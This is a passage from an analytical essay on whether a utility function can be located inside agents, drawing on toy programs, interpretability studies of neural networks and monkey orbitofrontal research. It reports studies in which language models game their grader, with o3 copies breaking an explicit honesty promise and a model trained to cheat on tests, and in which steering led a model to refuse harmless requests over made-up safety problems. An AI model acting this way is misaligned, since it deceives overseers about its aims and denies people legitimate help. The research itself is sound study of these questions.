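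The program's map of the world may also depend on its goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) notes that standard accounts of purposeful behaviour separate the description of the world from the specification of what is desirable, and considers the alternative that both emerge together from an agent's goal. A program built that way might distinguish between two rooms only if the difference matters to its goal. Changing the goal would then change both the map and the rewards, and reinforcement learning has no separate name for their common source.

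The test can't identify a utility in a program that keeps only derived numbers. If the two-room program stores 9 and 8.5 and picks the larger, it doesn't calculate these numbers from anything else, but it also doesn't calculate any other evaluation from them. We could relax the definition and call them the utility. The same two numbers would then be derived values in one program and the basic goal in another that behaves identically. The transformer that learned chess from Stockfish's ratings is a practical example of a program with only derived numbers, since it has no scores for finished games.

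The table gives the results for the original two-room program.

| Criterion | What it picks | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change | Payments and discount, plus the map if the building never changes | Observations affect beliefs more than preferences | Fixed map and changing thirst |
| Shortest description | Nothing, since two instructions are shorter | The shortest modules are the meaningful ones | Sign-flipped payments; 0.9 × 0.9 stored as 0.81 |
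| Ku's conditions | Payments | The agent is coherent and largely rational | Short-sighted planning looks like impatience |
| Kosoy's measure | No internal part; a constant utility fits best | Simple goals are likelier, and doing well by chance is unlikely | Programs with the same policy; agents too weak to reach their goals |
| Predictive fit | No internal part; any utility that separates the two routes | Softmax choice and a suitable list of variables | Sign-flipped payments; the room scores as well as the payment |
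| Changing the consequences | Exit payments | The agent adapts, and the diagram includes what it cares about | Thermostats and frozen networks |
| Direction of derivation | Payments, after the flattening step | The numbers compared before acting are evaluations | Only derived values stored; payments calculated from beliefs |

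## Experiments on trained neural networks

Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs score well, but nobody labels the resulting parts as programmers did for Stockfish and KataGo. Researchers who look for a utility function inside a trained network have to decide what would count as one, find something that fits, and test whether it affects what the network does.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

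In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a warehouse until each stands on a target square. The agent can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its training rewards were +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for each step. If a level has four boxes and none is pushed off its target, a 20-step solution earns 12 points and a 30-step solution earns 11.

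The network takes as input a small picture of the level, in which each target is a red pixel. It has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the picture. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all of them and labeled 75. The most important are 59 path channels, which hold the plan. For example, a high number at some square in a "box-down" channel means that the plan is to push a box down from there. The researchers edited the channels for box and agent movements to make the agent take a different action of their choosing, and this worked 88% of the time.

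The first set of weights, called the encoder, responds to a target's red pixel by putting positive activity into the path channels beside that pixel, and it does something similar at the boxes. This activity forms short path segments. Further weights extend the segments forwards from the box and backwards from the target until they meet or hit an obstacle. A wall produces negative activity, which spreads back along the segment and erases it. If a box still has two possible routes, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

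So the network does score its plans in a way, because the strength of the activity along a path determines whether the path survives. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this strength to a Q function, which gives the value of each action in each situation. But it differs from the Q function that the training rewards imply. The penalty of 0.1 per step should make the activity weaker on longer paths, but the researchers found no such effect. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because its two segments meet sooner and the first complete path tends to survive. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes comes from how quickly the weights extend a path, and isn't stored as a separate number as the discount was in the two-room program.

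The negative activity at walls is also hard to classify. It reflects the fact that a box can't go there, and it also marks the path as bad. When the researchers forced the activity near one wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. We could call this a false belief about the wall or an inflated value for the route. A reader of the umbrella program that stored only products of credences and utilities faced the same choice.

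If the utility is whatever the program doesn't calculate from anything else, the path activity doesn't qualify, because the network recalculates it from the picture. The encoder weights that start a path at each red pixel are a better candidate. Without them, the segments that start from the boxes would have nothing to connect to. But these weights only start a path at each target. They don't assign a number to each outcome, so they don't determine, for example, how many extra steps would be worth taking to get one more box onto its target.

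The network also has an output that its designers call a value. It predicts total future reward, and the training algorithm used it to adjust the weights. The output doesn't affect the choice of move, so deleting it after training wouldn't change how the network plays. Anyone who searched the network for a variable that tracks reward would probably find this output first.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Earlier studies had found parts of such a system. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues partly redirected a network by editing the activity that tracks where the goal of the maze is. That edit could count as changing the network's goal or as giving it a false belief about the goal's location. In 2024 Erik Jenner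 and colleagues reported evidence that a strong chess network looks a few moves ahead. This is evidence of planning but doesn't show what the network's goal is, since a network trying to lose would also need to look ahead.

### What a probe or a steering experiment can show

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity off a network's internal activity. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum, w·x + b, where x is the list of activations and w and b are learned in training. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read the Sokoban network's planned moves. Editing the activity along their probe for the agent's moves produced the intended action 20.7% of the time, while editing the agent channels that Taufeeque and colleagues had identified by inspection produced it 53.2% of the time. The probe had put some of its weight on channels whose activity only correlates with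 the plan. A probe can therefore predict a quantity accurately from activity that the network doesn't use for it.

Steering changes the activity and checks whether the behaviour follows, so it does show that something matters to the choice. It doesn't show what that something is. Take the two-room program with a credence of 0.8 that Left leads to room A. It goes Right, because Q(Left) is 8.1 and Q(Right) is 8.5. Suppose an experimenter who has no labels finds four of its numbers and raises them one at a time:

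| Number raised | Q(Left) | Move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | Right |
| Credence that Left leads to A, from 0.8 to 1 | 9 | Left |
| Payment at A's exit, from 10 to 11 | 8.82 | Left |
| V(A), from 10 to 11 | 8.82 | Left |
| Q(Left), from 8.1 to 9.1 | 9.1 | Left |

All of these experiments succeed, although the first number is a belief, the second is a reward and the other two are values. Probing would have the same problem. In a set of buildings that differ only in the reward at A, that reward, V(A) and Q(Left) all rise and fall together, so a probe for any of them would predict the program's choices.

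Better experiments can separate Q(Left), V(A) and the payment by choosing carefully what to vary and what to hold fixed. If the program gets new evidence about the doors while the payments stay the same, Q(Left) changes but V(A) and the payment do not. Overwriting separates V(A) from the payment, because the program restores only V(A).

### Utilities that fit a language model's choices

Before researchers can train a probe for utility, they need some utilities for it to predict. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, got them by asking 23 language models to choose between outcomes. There were 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model saw two at a time, in both orders, and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then gave each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), choosing the numbers that best fit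 the answers under this formula:

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

Such numbers fit badly if the preferences are cyclic, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, and the fit improved as models got bigger. Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the means and variances from the models' internal activity. In larger models, the probes' predictions matched the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They concluded that the models contain representations of utility.

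The probing experiment only reads the models' activity, so it can't show that the models use this information to choose. A model might represent how much people like parrots just because that helps it predict what people write. Some evidence suggests that the fitted utilities matter outside the forced choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

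Mazeika and colleagues also found that the fitted numbers cover derived desires as well as basic ones. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. One starting state might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending and the other a 20% chance. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states are worth 0.7 and 0.2. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities tended to follow this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

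The models treated uncertain events similarly. The utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. Suppose there are only two candidates, with utilities of 3 and 1. The event is worth 2.5 if the first has a 75% chance of being the Democrat who wins, and 1.5 if that chance is 25%. A probe that tracked the fitted utility would register this change even though only the model's beliefs about who was likely to win had changed. The more closely a model follows expected utility theory, the more its utilities for uncertain events depend on its beliefs.

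### The preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, went further by intervening on the activity that their probe used as input. They gave two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and let them choose which to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices, then trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the activity at the end of each task's text. They call the probe's list of weights, w, the preference vector.

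The researchers wanted to know whether this vector is an evaluative representation, meaning one that represents how good something is from the model's point of view rather than what it is like. For example, an ice cream can be good or cold, but only "good" is an evaluation. They first tested whether the probe predicts preferences in new cases. On unseen tasks, the correlation between its predictions and the fitted utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the training, the correlations on that topic were 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen. A probe on a separate model that only encodes text did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't seem to explain all of the accuracy.

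The second test was whether the probe's reading for a task changes when the model's preference changes. Gilg and colleagues put instructions such as "you adore cheese" before the tasks, and the shifts in the probe's readings correlated closely with the shifts in the model's choices (r ≈ 0.95 on the relevant tasks). In a stricter version, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the character the model was playing. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the task that matched the new interest had the largest rise in the probe's reading out of 50 tasks.

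They also told the model to play an evil character. They filled in answers to 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless requests on the same topics, then compared the probe's readings at the end of the answers. For Gemma's ordinary assistant character, the harmful cases scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. For the evil character, they scored 1.15 higher. The text encoder's readings did not reverse. The probe's readings reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. At the end of the request, and at both points in Qwen, the difference shrank towards zero for the evil character but did not change sign.

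In the third test, steering, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to Gemma's activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. As the vector's strength went from −6% to +6% of the activity's usual magnitude, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions of the same size had no effect. They picked this range after looking at the results, partly to keep the model coherent, but an effect this large can't be due to that choice.

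None of the steering methods tried had this effect on Qwen, even though the probe predicted its preferences better than it predicted Gemma's. Qwen might store the information that controls its choices elsewhere, or in a form that steering along a single direction doesn't affect. The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether steering would work.

### Goal, belief or both

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, though nobody trained it to. Gilg and colleagues asked both models to say statements that the models knew to be true or false. The average readings for true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. The vector might partly represent what the model believes, or it might represent a preference for saying true things. Even if it represents a preference, the reading would still have to depend on the model's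 beliefs about the statements.

Telling Gemma to be a compulsive liar helps to decide whether the vector represents beliefs or preferences. A liar still needs to know which statements are false, so a simple record of the model's beliefs should stay the same. Instead, the readings reversed from +1.9 to −1.84, as they should if the vector represents a preference. However, the text encoder's readings for true and false statements also reversed in one comparison where the prompt demanded lies. A description of the conversation may therefore be enough to produce the reversal, so this result is weaker evidence than the reversal for the evil character.

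I think the vector is best read as carrying an evaluation that depends on beliefs, much as Q(Left) depends on both the payments and the credence about the doors. The three tests don't require it to be anything more basic. A task could get a high evaluation for its own sake or because Gemma predicts that the result will please the user, and steering the final evaluation would change the choice in both cases.

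The changes of character also make it harder to assign Gemma a single utility function. As with the thirst sensor in the two-room building, they can be described in two ways. Gemma's preferences might change with the prompt, or it might have a fixed rule to favour whatever the present character would favour, along with a belief about who that character is. Gilg and colleagues found some sharing between characters. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, but the probe trained on the assistant still predicted them with a correlation of +0.243. A probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would do worse, though this one still leaves most of the evil character's preferences unexplained.

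Other results suggest that the vector represents more than the model's preference for doing a task. In open conversation, steering Gemma negatively along the vector made it refuse harmless requests because of safety problems it had made up. Steering it positively raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, but also led it to refuse some tasks as beneath it. If the vector represented only a preference for doing the task, positive steering should not have produced refusals.

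Gilg and colleagues say they have shown that an evaluative direction exists, but they don't claim it is the only one. Several directions at right angles to each other track preferences on tasks like those used in training. The first test therefore selects too many candidates to identify a privileged component, and the researchers would need another reason to call one of them the utility.

### Neurons that predict a correct answer

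The word "value" is more specific in the work of Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They give a finished answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The value of a half-finished answer is then the chance that the model will go on to get it right:

V(s) = expected value of r, given the text s so far

A half-finished solution has a value of 0.7 if a model would complete it correctly seven times out of ten. Xu and colleagues trained a probe to estimate this value from the activity in one layer of a network. They then removed the inputs to which the probe gave the least weight, and found that it worked about as well with fewer than 1% of its original inputs. They call the remaining inputs value neurons.

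To test whether the network depends on these neurons, they took a model with 7 billion parameters, set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time, and gave it mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly. The last column is for neurons chosen by Wanda, an existing method for finding the important parts of a network. The unchanged model answered 75.2% correctly.

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Wanda's neurons zeroed |
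|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 65.8 |

Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy on another set of mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, but had a much smaller effect on factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one recall test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

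Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They don't know whether probes trained on different samples of the model's answers would select the same neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with coordinates that normally carry very large numbers, and zeroing those coordinates could disrupt a network whatever they represent. Wanda's result in layer 3 shows that neurons selected without reference to reward can matter a lot too.

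Even if further work removes these doubts, an estimate of the chance of a correct answer is a belief. A student who wanted to fail an exam would need the same estimate as one who wanted to pass. AlphaZero's v is a similar estimate, but its search uses v to choose moves. Xu and colleagues haven't shown that the language model favours lines of reasoning because their value is high. The experimenters also defined the reward r as correctness, so they would have been probing for correctness whatever the model was trying to do. Future experiments could ask a model to give wrong answers on purpose. An estimate of correctness should then fall, while an estimate of success at the model's current aim should stay high.

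The loss of accuracy doesn't settle the question either. A model would do badly if it no longer preferred correct answers, but also if it could no longer judge whether its reasoning was going well or do algebra.

The forecast isn't very accurate before the model starts to answer. Given one question that the model will get right and one that it will get wrong, the value neurons score the first higher about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Predicting from question length alone gives 62%, and for the smallest model it is more accurate than the value neurons. By the end of an answer, the figure for the value neurons is mostly above 80%.

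Xu and colleagues also found neurons that track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. They named these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. In one application, a model wrote four versions of each paragraph and a search procedure kept the one with the highest reading from these neurons. Average accuracy on mathematics problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the procedure kept a version at random. The reading serves as an evaluation function here because the researchers put it into a program that picks the highest score. The model on its own might not use the reading this way, so the result applies only to the combined program.

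### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experimenter can learn something about a model's aims without finding where it stores them. During training, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and the model might come to aim for a high score instead of what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, these two aims lead to the same actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believe the grader rewards.

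They did this by training a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, all written as if some false claim were true. Their first attempts changed beliefs about only one authority, and these failed. For example, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which EU law required a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and it adopted the style. The model still aimed to please the leadership, but its new belief about the law had led to a new belief about the leadership.

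The researchers therefore set the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while the leadership values honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The models were two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

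| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). Højmark and colleagues use this scale for their coding-style tests, which involved harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can move only slightly closer to that limit. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

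The method was tested on models whose aims were known because each had been trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please every time. Training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is close to the test in which Kenton and colleagues change the consequences of an agent's actions, except that here only the model's beliefs about the consequences change. The experimenters don't need to know which activations hold the belief or the goal, but they do have to assume that the documents changed the model's beliefs and not its tastes. A model that had read a lot of praise for double quotation marks might start to like them. This is less likely to explain the results because each copy reads equal amounts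 about both authorities, and the documents describe what the authorities want without showing models that comply. Still, the researchers can't rule out that something else about the documents favoured one side. Both copies of the early version also broke the promise much less often than the same model had before reading the documents, so the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general.

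Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to avoid modification or gain influence later. In the two-room building, giving both exits the same reward settled a similar question about room A. The equivalent test here would be to convince a model that the grader's verdict will have no further effects. If it pursued approval only as a means, it should then stop trying to please the grader.

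Researchers have also begun to find representations of the grader inside networks. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that steering its model Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. As with the credence in the two-room program, we should expect this effect if the representation is a belief about what the grader rewards, so we can't tell from it whether the model also has a goal of pleasing the grader.

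### How much of a large network anyone knows

All of these studies describe small parts of the networks they examine. Even in the Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels have no label, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that some of the unexplained activity matters on harder levels. Language models are much larger, and any goals they may have are harder to define than putting boxes on targets.

Two of the leading teams no longer make a complete explanation their main aim. Lindsey writes that Anthropic changed partly because it needs to investigate actual misbehaviour, such as attacks on real computer systems, and partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may reveal less. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability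 team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some researchers are more hopeful about explaining whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues that we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had thought that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons, but Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to poor tools and the design of early networks. In the last layer of one well-known image network, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata offers this view as a working hypothesis. If it is right, white-box knowledge of a large model may be much closer than the change of priorities suggests, though someone would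 still have to identify which neurons make up the goal.

A newer method produces labels automatically. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a piece of the original model's activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The descriptions became more informative during training and helped the researchers find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

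The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. If the second copy can reconstruct an activity equally well from "the model wants to finish the task" or "the model expects to finish the task", the training does not favor either description. The copies also learned words like "wants" and "expects" from human writing, so the method starts with the labels people use to describe each other, which Armstrong's white-box knowledge leaves out.

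## What brain research shows about stored values

Economists describe people's choices with utility functions and rarely study how the brain makes those choices. Milton Friedman defended this approach in 1953 by comparing people to an expert billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he had worked out the geometry but need not know any. On this view, people choose as if they were comparing utilities, and a utility function only needs to predict their choices. Hayden and Niv (2021) write in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that some economists consider what the brain actually does to be entirely outside their subject.

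Neuroeconomists, who study choice by recording brain activity, mostly take the theory literally and suppose that the brain gives each option a number on a common scale, then compares the numbers. They have looked for these numbers mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes.

### Choosing between juices

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from single orbitofrontal cells in monkeys that were choosing between two juices. The amounts varied, and a monkey that preferred apple juice would still take grape juice if there was enough of it. The ratio of amounts at which the monkey switches gives the relative value of the juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of apple and three of grape, a drop of apple is worth three drops of grape to that monkey.

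Because monkeys are not perfectly consistent, the researchers fit a curve to many choices. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, use the following one, apart from an extra term for the conditions of the experiment:

P(monkey chooses B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A))

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts of the two juices, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The monkey is indifferent when the sum in brackets is 0, so one drop of A is worth exp(−a₀/a₁) drops of B. If a₀ is −2.2 and a₁ is 2, one drop of A is worth about three drops of B, and the monkey would choose six drops of B over one of A 92% of the time.

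*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three kinds of cell found in the 2006 experiment. The table shows what each kind would track if one drop of apple juice were worth three drops of grape juice. Values are in drops of grape juice.

| Offer | Choice | Offer value cell for apple | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
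| 1 apple or 1 grape | Apple | 3 | 3 | Apple |
| 1 apple or 6 grape | Grape | 3 | 6 | Grape |
| 3 apple or 6 grape | Apple | 9 | 9 | Apple |

These three variables explained the cells' activity better than the others Padoa-Schioppa and Assad tried, such as the sum of the two offers' values or the difference between those values. The offer value cells are the best candidates for a stored value, because the other two kinds of cell track something that depends on the choice.

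These cells responded the same way whether the apple juice was on the left or the right, and whichever way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher had earlier found activity related to reward in an area involved in eye movements, where each cell responds to a particular part of the scene. *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) describes the resulting dispute over whether the brain values goods or the actions of obtaining them. In the two-room program, a Q belongs to an action and a utility to an outcome, so cells whose activity doesn't depend on the action look more like a utility.

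But these cells may also track many things that belong in a Q. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review evidence that orbitofrontal activity reflects the delay before a reward, its probability and the effort needed to get it. So if a monkey learned that a juice was more likely to arrive, a cell that tracks the offer's value would fire differently, even though the monkey liked the juice no more than before.

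In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that a cell tracking the value of one juice responds the same way whatever the alternative is, which they called menu invariance. This matters for transitivity, which Padoa-Schioppa called "the hallmark of rational economic choice" in Harvard University's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007). Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If each juice has the same value in every pairing and the monkey always takes the juice with the higher value, its choices must be transitive.

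A cell's firing rate on its own doesn't give the value, though. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that offer value cells adapt to the range of values available, so the same rate can stand for a small amount of juice in one session and a large amount in another. The monkeys' preferences did not shift when the range changed, so some later part of the circuit must correct for the adaptation. Someone with a record of every spike would need to find that correction to work out the value.

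### Stimulating the cells

A recording of brain activity, like a probe of a language model, can't show whether the activity affects the choice. Ballesta and colleagues tested this by passing electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex during choices.

In the first experiment by Ballesta and colleagues, monkeys saw two offers one after the other. A current of at least 100 microamps during the first offer made them favour the second, and a current during the second made them favour the first. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkey could start comparing, also made choices more erratic. They conclude that a strong current disrupts the valuation of whichever offer is on the screen. A monkey that failed to take in the offer might behave similarly, so this experiment alone is weak evidence about value.

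The second experiment used a weaker current, 50 microamps, to raise activity instead of disrupting it. Cells for the two juices lie mixed together, so no electrode could stimulate only the apple cells. Ballesta and colleagues relied instead on the cells' adaptation to range. Suppose the apple offers in a session cover 4 units of value and the grape offers cover 10, and both sets of cells fire between 0 and 20 spikes a second. If the current adds 2 spikes a second to each, that is a tenth of the firing range, equivalent to 0.4 units of value for apple and 1 for grape. The monkey should therefore shift towards grape, or towards apple if the apple offers have the wider range.

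This happened in both monkeys over 97 sessions. The researchers sometimes ran two consecutive sessions with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the ranges. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they normally do when the juice they choose is more valuable. General distraction would not explain why the direction of the shift depended on the range.

However, as with steering in the two-room program, the result doesn't show whether the current raised a value or a belief. A monkey that wrongly expected more juice from each offer would also choose differently and respond faster.

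*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison without changing the offer values. This supports treating valuation and comparison as separate steps, like calculating the Qs and then picking the larger.

Skular, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Neuromodulation of risk preferences encoded in human orbitofrontal cortex activity* that stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex made people's choices more risk-averse. They describe the change as one in preference, but a lower credence in winning can also make choices more risk-averse. A person offered either £10 for certain or a 50% chance of £25 would take the gamble if their utility were proportional to money, since the gamble would be worth 12.5, against 10 for the certain option. They would refuse it if their utility were the square root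 of the amount, since the gamble would be worth 2.5 and the certain £10 about 3.2. They would also refuse it if their utility stayed proportional to money but their credence in winning fell to 0.35, since the gamble would then be worth 8.75.

### Hayden and Niv's objections

Hayden and Niv argue that the brain can calculate values when it needs to but usually chooses in other ways. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item or outcome, on a scale that applies to all goods. They do not mean the expected sum of future rewards, so in the two-room program their argument is about the payment, not V(A). If offer value cells respond to an expectation that already includes probability and delay, they could exist even if Hayden and Niv are right that the brain has no general scale for the worth of outcomes.

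Some of their objections are about measurement. Experimenters infer value from choices, but choices also depend on other things, such as a habit of pressing the same button or how long the animal looks at each option. If these influences count as part of the value, and an apple's value changes whenever someone has just eaten, chosen or even seen an orange, then the value explains nothing beyond what the record of events already explains. Supporters of neural value accept that researchers have to infer it from choices. *The case for economics when dealing with biological reinforcement*, on the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's website, acknowledges that nobody can measure subjective value directly.

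The recordings also have other possible explanations. Valuable things attract attention, cause excitement and make animals move more vigorously, so a cell that tracks any of these will seem to track value. Hayden and Niv add that cells might represent which juice is on offer. If cells responded to three juices with random strengths, a sixth of them would by chance fire in the order of the monkey's preferences, and another sixth in the reverse order. This is a good objection to experiments with a few fixed rewards, but a weaker one to the juice-choice experiments, where amounts also vary and a cell has to follow the trade-off between kind and amount. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, still consider these two dimensions a fairly weak test, given how variable single cells are and how much training the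 animals get.

Hayden and Niv also point to earlier recordings by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, in which a cell responded weakly to a reward paired with a better one and strongly to the same reward paired with a worse one. These responses look like a record of preferences within each pair, which the brain could produce only after comparing the options. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think adaptation to the range of rewards explains them better, because the available rewards were different in each block of trials. Hayden and Niv reply that a preference code is the simpler explanation, and that when monkeys see two offers in turn, the response to the second tracks the difference in value between them.

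Hayden and Niv also describe a more general problem, which they call the "neuroeconomic relativity problem." Even if some cells follow an animal's preferences perfectly, an experimenter can show that they represent value rather than preference only by finding a case where the two differ, and experimenters learn about value only through preference. Hayden and Niv suggest two tests. If the cells represent value, their response to two cues that each promise 0.1 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, should match their response to one cue that promises 0.2 ml. Their response should also stay the same when experimenters change a preference without changing the reward, for example by repeatedly showing the animal one option. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run the first test. For the second, they cite evidence that activity in value-related areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex,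 does change along with such preferences.

The second test relies on the assumption that mere exposure doesn't change how much a reward is worth. But someone who comes to like a tune by hearing it often would probably say it is now worth more to them. Experimenters define value in terms of choices, but some of their findings don't follow from that definition. For example, the cells could have responded differently to apple juice when the alternative changed, and the monkeys under stimulation could have ignored the range of the offers.

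### Choosing without a common scale

Hayden and Niv describe several ways to choose without valuing each option. Someone looking for an apartment could give each one an overall score. But the person could instead compare two apartments on price, size and neighbourhood, and take the one that wins on more counts. Here is how three apartments might rank, with 1 as the best:

| Apartment | Price | Size | Neighbourhood |
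|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Apartment A beats B on price and size, B beats C on price and neighbourhood, and C beats A on size and neighbourhood. A person who chooses by counting wins will always pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of fixed values could produce these choices, because A would have to be worth more than itself. A full record of this person's reasoning would contain three rankings and a rule for counting wins, but no utility for any apartment.

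Such cycles show that a person can have stable preferences without a utility function, but not that people usually choose this way. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai accept that researchers can produce systematic cycles with carefully designed choices, but say that human and animal choices are mostly transitive. They also cite a study in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex violated transitivity more often than healthy people when choosing between foods. That is what one would expect if the damage had impaired a system of values. However, the counting rule also gives transitive choices for many sets of apartments, so transitive choices don't prove that a common scale exists.

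Other systems can contain numbers that correlate with value without containing the value itself. When a bee swarm looks for a new home, sites differ in about 20 features that matter, but each scout checks only three or four of those features, and does so badly. Scouts that find a good enough site signal its quality to the others and compete for followers until one site wins. An observer could find that the scouts' signals correlate with site quality, but the decision comes mostly from bees recruiting more bees.

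Hayden and Niv's preferred alternative is learning a policy directly. In a design called actor-critic, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation, and the actor learns which action to take. If the critic's estimate is two drops of juice and an action brings three, the error is +1 and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, always choosing the third action. The fourth action brings just as much juice, but it has the same weight as the worst one. Nobody could recover the amounts of juice from the actor's weights, and the critic stores only one average for the whole situation.

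Some human experiments fit this kind of learning. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options was better at winning rewards, and which of two others was better at avoiding punishments. Suppose the worse option in the reward pair wins £1 a quarter of the time, and the better option in the punishment pair loses £1 a quarter of the time. The first gains 25p on average and the second loses 25p. When people had to choose between options like these, they tended to pick the one that sometimes led to a punishment. They had learned to choose it because it was the better of its pair, and to avoid the other because it was the worse of its pair. People might make this mistake if they valued each option relative to its usual partner, but not if they compared the expected amounts.

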